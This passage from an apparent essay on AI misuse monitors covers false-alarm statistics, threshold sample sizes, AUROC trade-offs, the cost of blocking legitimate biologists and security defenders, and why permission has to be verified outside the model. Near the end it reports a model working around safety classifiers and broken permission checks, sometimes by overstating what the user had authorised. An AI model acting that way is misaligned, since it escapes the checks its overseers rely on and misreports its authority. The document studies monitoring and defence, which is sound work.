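False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a monitor checks an agent *n* times and each check has an independent chance *p* of a false alarm, then

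chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 40% after 10 independent checks and 64% after 20. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the true chance could be as low as 5%, or somewhat higher than these figures. An operator can measure it only by counting false alarms per task, not by collecting more data on single checks.

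Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless examples. The most cautious usable threshold is the highest score among *m* harmless tasks. It fails to keep false alarms below a rate *α* only if none of the *m* tasks came from the top-scoring share *α* of harmless tasks, which has a probability of (1 − *α*)ᵐ. To be 95% confident of a 5% rate, that probability has to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 harmless tasks. One of Gao's agent tests had only 23, so no threshold qualified and the monitor never raised an alarm. By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tasks. An operator who wanted that assurance for toxicologists in particular would need about 3,000 separate harmless toxicology tasks, and would still not know how much misuse the threshold catches.

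Optimising AUROC can even make a monitor worse in practice. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results and calls this exploratory, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting backfired. The result still shows that the monitor with the higher AUROC isn't always the better one to deploy. *PSA*, a post on measuring detectors of misaligned behaviour, recommends reporting detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which would at least show operators the available trade-offs.

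Activations can still be useful. For high-stakes requests, adding them to a simple text-based monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64%. Gao objects to inferring from a good score that an alarm will work, and none of the four tests met every condition for that inference.

### Is a wide margin worth it?

In the illustrative day, the weak probe stops about 73 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Blocking on its flags is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request does at least 73 times as much good as stopping a legitimate one does damage. The ratio is about 14 with the better probe and 1.6 with the second check.

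A ratio of 73 to 1 looks like a bad trade-off for phishing emails but might be a good one for biological weapons. In a planning exercise described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, pairs of a biologist and an AI specialist designed a way to protect rice against an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team trying to develop a new biological weapon. If a single successful attack could kill a great many people, a developer can reasonably accept inconveniencing many biologists, particularly before it knows how well its classifiers withstand jailbreaks.

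This argument is easy to take too far, because the expected benefit of blocking a harmful request is much smaller than the harm of a catastrophe. Most people who send such a request would never carry it through, and some of those who would can rephrase it or get what they need from another model. A comparison with 73 frustrated researchers therefore has to multiply the harm of the catastrophe by the probability that the sender would carry it through and the probability that the block would stop them.

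The frustration also falls almost entirely on people who work on the subject. Even with the better probe, a defender who makes 10 legitimate requests about it in a day has about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm that day, if the errors are independent. Someone responding to a break-in may not have time to contest a blocked request. A teacher preparing a course on epidemics may stop using the model, and counting blocked requests would miss that loss.

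Little of this burden seems to come from the model itself. Without the extra classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused at most 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in Anthropic's tests. With the classifiers on, an automated attacker built by the testing company Gray Swan tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions about hacking and got useful answers to only two, both dual-use. Anthropic reports this as evidence of robustness, and I agree, but a defender with the same dual-use questions would presumably have fared no better.

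The wide margin is easiest to defend as a temporary measure for a few subjects where a single miss could do irreversible harm. It is also easier to defend if the fallback model is decent and professionals can get verified quickly. The large cuts since Fable 5's launch suggest that the original margin was wider than necessary, though Anthropic could hardly have known by how much. Blocking defenders is much more likely to do net harm in ordinary cybercrime, where misses are frequent, recoverable and spread over many models.

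### Why permission has to come from outside

Better probes would reduce all of these problems, but they couldn't determine whether a user has permission. Gao's formal argument is that a model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so anything the activations reveal could in principle be worked out from the input alone. If two people send the same words in the same context, the activations are the same even if only one of them has permission.

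If 90 hired penetration testers and 10 intruders send identical requests for an exploit, a monitor whose only input is the conversation must flag all of them or none. It therefore either raises 90 false alarms or misses 10 intruders. No amount of training data changes this, but a record of which 90 accounts belong to verified testers would distinguish the two groups.

A claim of permission in the prompt doesn't show that a user is authorised, because a fraudster can make the same claim and a model may believe it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A probe that detected the model's impression of whether a user was authorised would be wrong when the model had been fooled.

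Even imperfect verification can help as much as a much better probe. On the illustrative day, verified users might send 80,000 of the 100,000 legitimate requests and 10 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the operator stops blocking verified users, the weak probe's false alarms fall from 68,600 to 13,720, and it loses only about 9 of its 943 detections. About 6% of its flags are then correct, nearly the same as with the better probe. This approach leaves out people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, such as students and independent researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applications for Mythos from organisations.

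### Watching people who have permission

Verification establishes who somebody is at the time of the check. It doesn't stop a thief from taking over the account, or an employee from using it for a private grudge. Permission also depends on the target, since an exploit that is legitimate on the servers covered by a penetration tester's contract is a crime on servers outside it.

The model can also exceed its permission, even when the user is trustworthy. While monitoring its own internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. The users were presumably Anthropic's own staff, who are about as well vetted as users can be. Checking their identity would have caught none of these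 cases, because the workarounds were the model's doing.

So verified users need a different kind of monitoring, which compares each action with what they have permission to do. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes such a service for AI agents. The service reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, checks whether the agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and can stop the conversation. According to OpenAI, a flag means someone should review the actions but doesn't establish that the user or the agent did anything wrong.

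A probe could help choose which sessions to review, as it does for Fable. For a penetration tester, though, the deciding evidence would usually be the address of the server the agent attacked, which the reviewer can find in the tool's log and compare with the contract.
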